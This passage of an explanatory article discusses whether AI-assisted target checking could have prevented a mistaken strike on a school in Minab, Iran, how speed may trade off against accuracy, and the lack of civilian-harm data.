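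Albergotti argues that AI would probably have caught this error. Software can compare satellite images of thousands of sites and search for each address online, and an Iranian business directory listed the school. Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps that would refer anything odd to a person. Checking targets is a good use for AI because an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes.

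There is little measured evidence for this defence. The Intercept reports that in an Army exercise an AI assistant cut the time taken to assess the risk to civilians by 97 percent. That could make checks possible where there had been no time for them, but the figure does not show whether the faster assessments were right. In Minab, the commanders already had an accurate warning and did not act on it.

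Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, has been wary of claims that AI will solve the problem. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

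Faster targeting can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If an army attacks 100 targets and gets 2 percent of them wrong, it makes two mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets the army attack 400 targets in the same time, it makes four. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the extra strikes shorten the war.

Nobody can yet make this comparison with actual figures from Iran. In May, Cooper said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after the use of 13,629 munitions. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of reported civilian harm, some presumably caused by Israeli strikes. Cooper also said the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Pentagon had begun building a database to track civilian harm but stopped in 2025.
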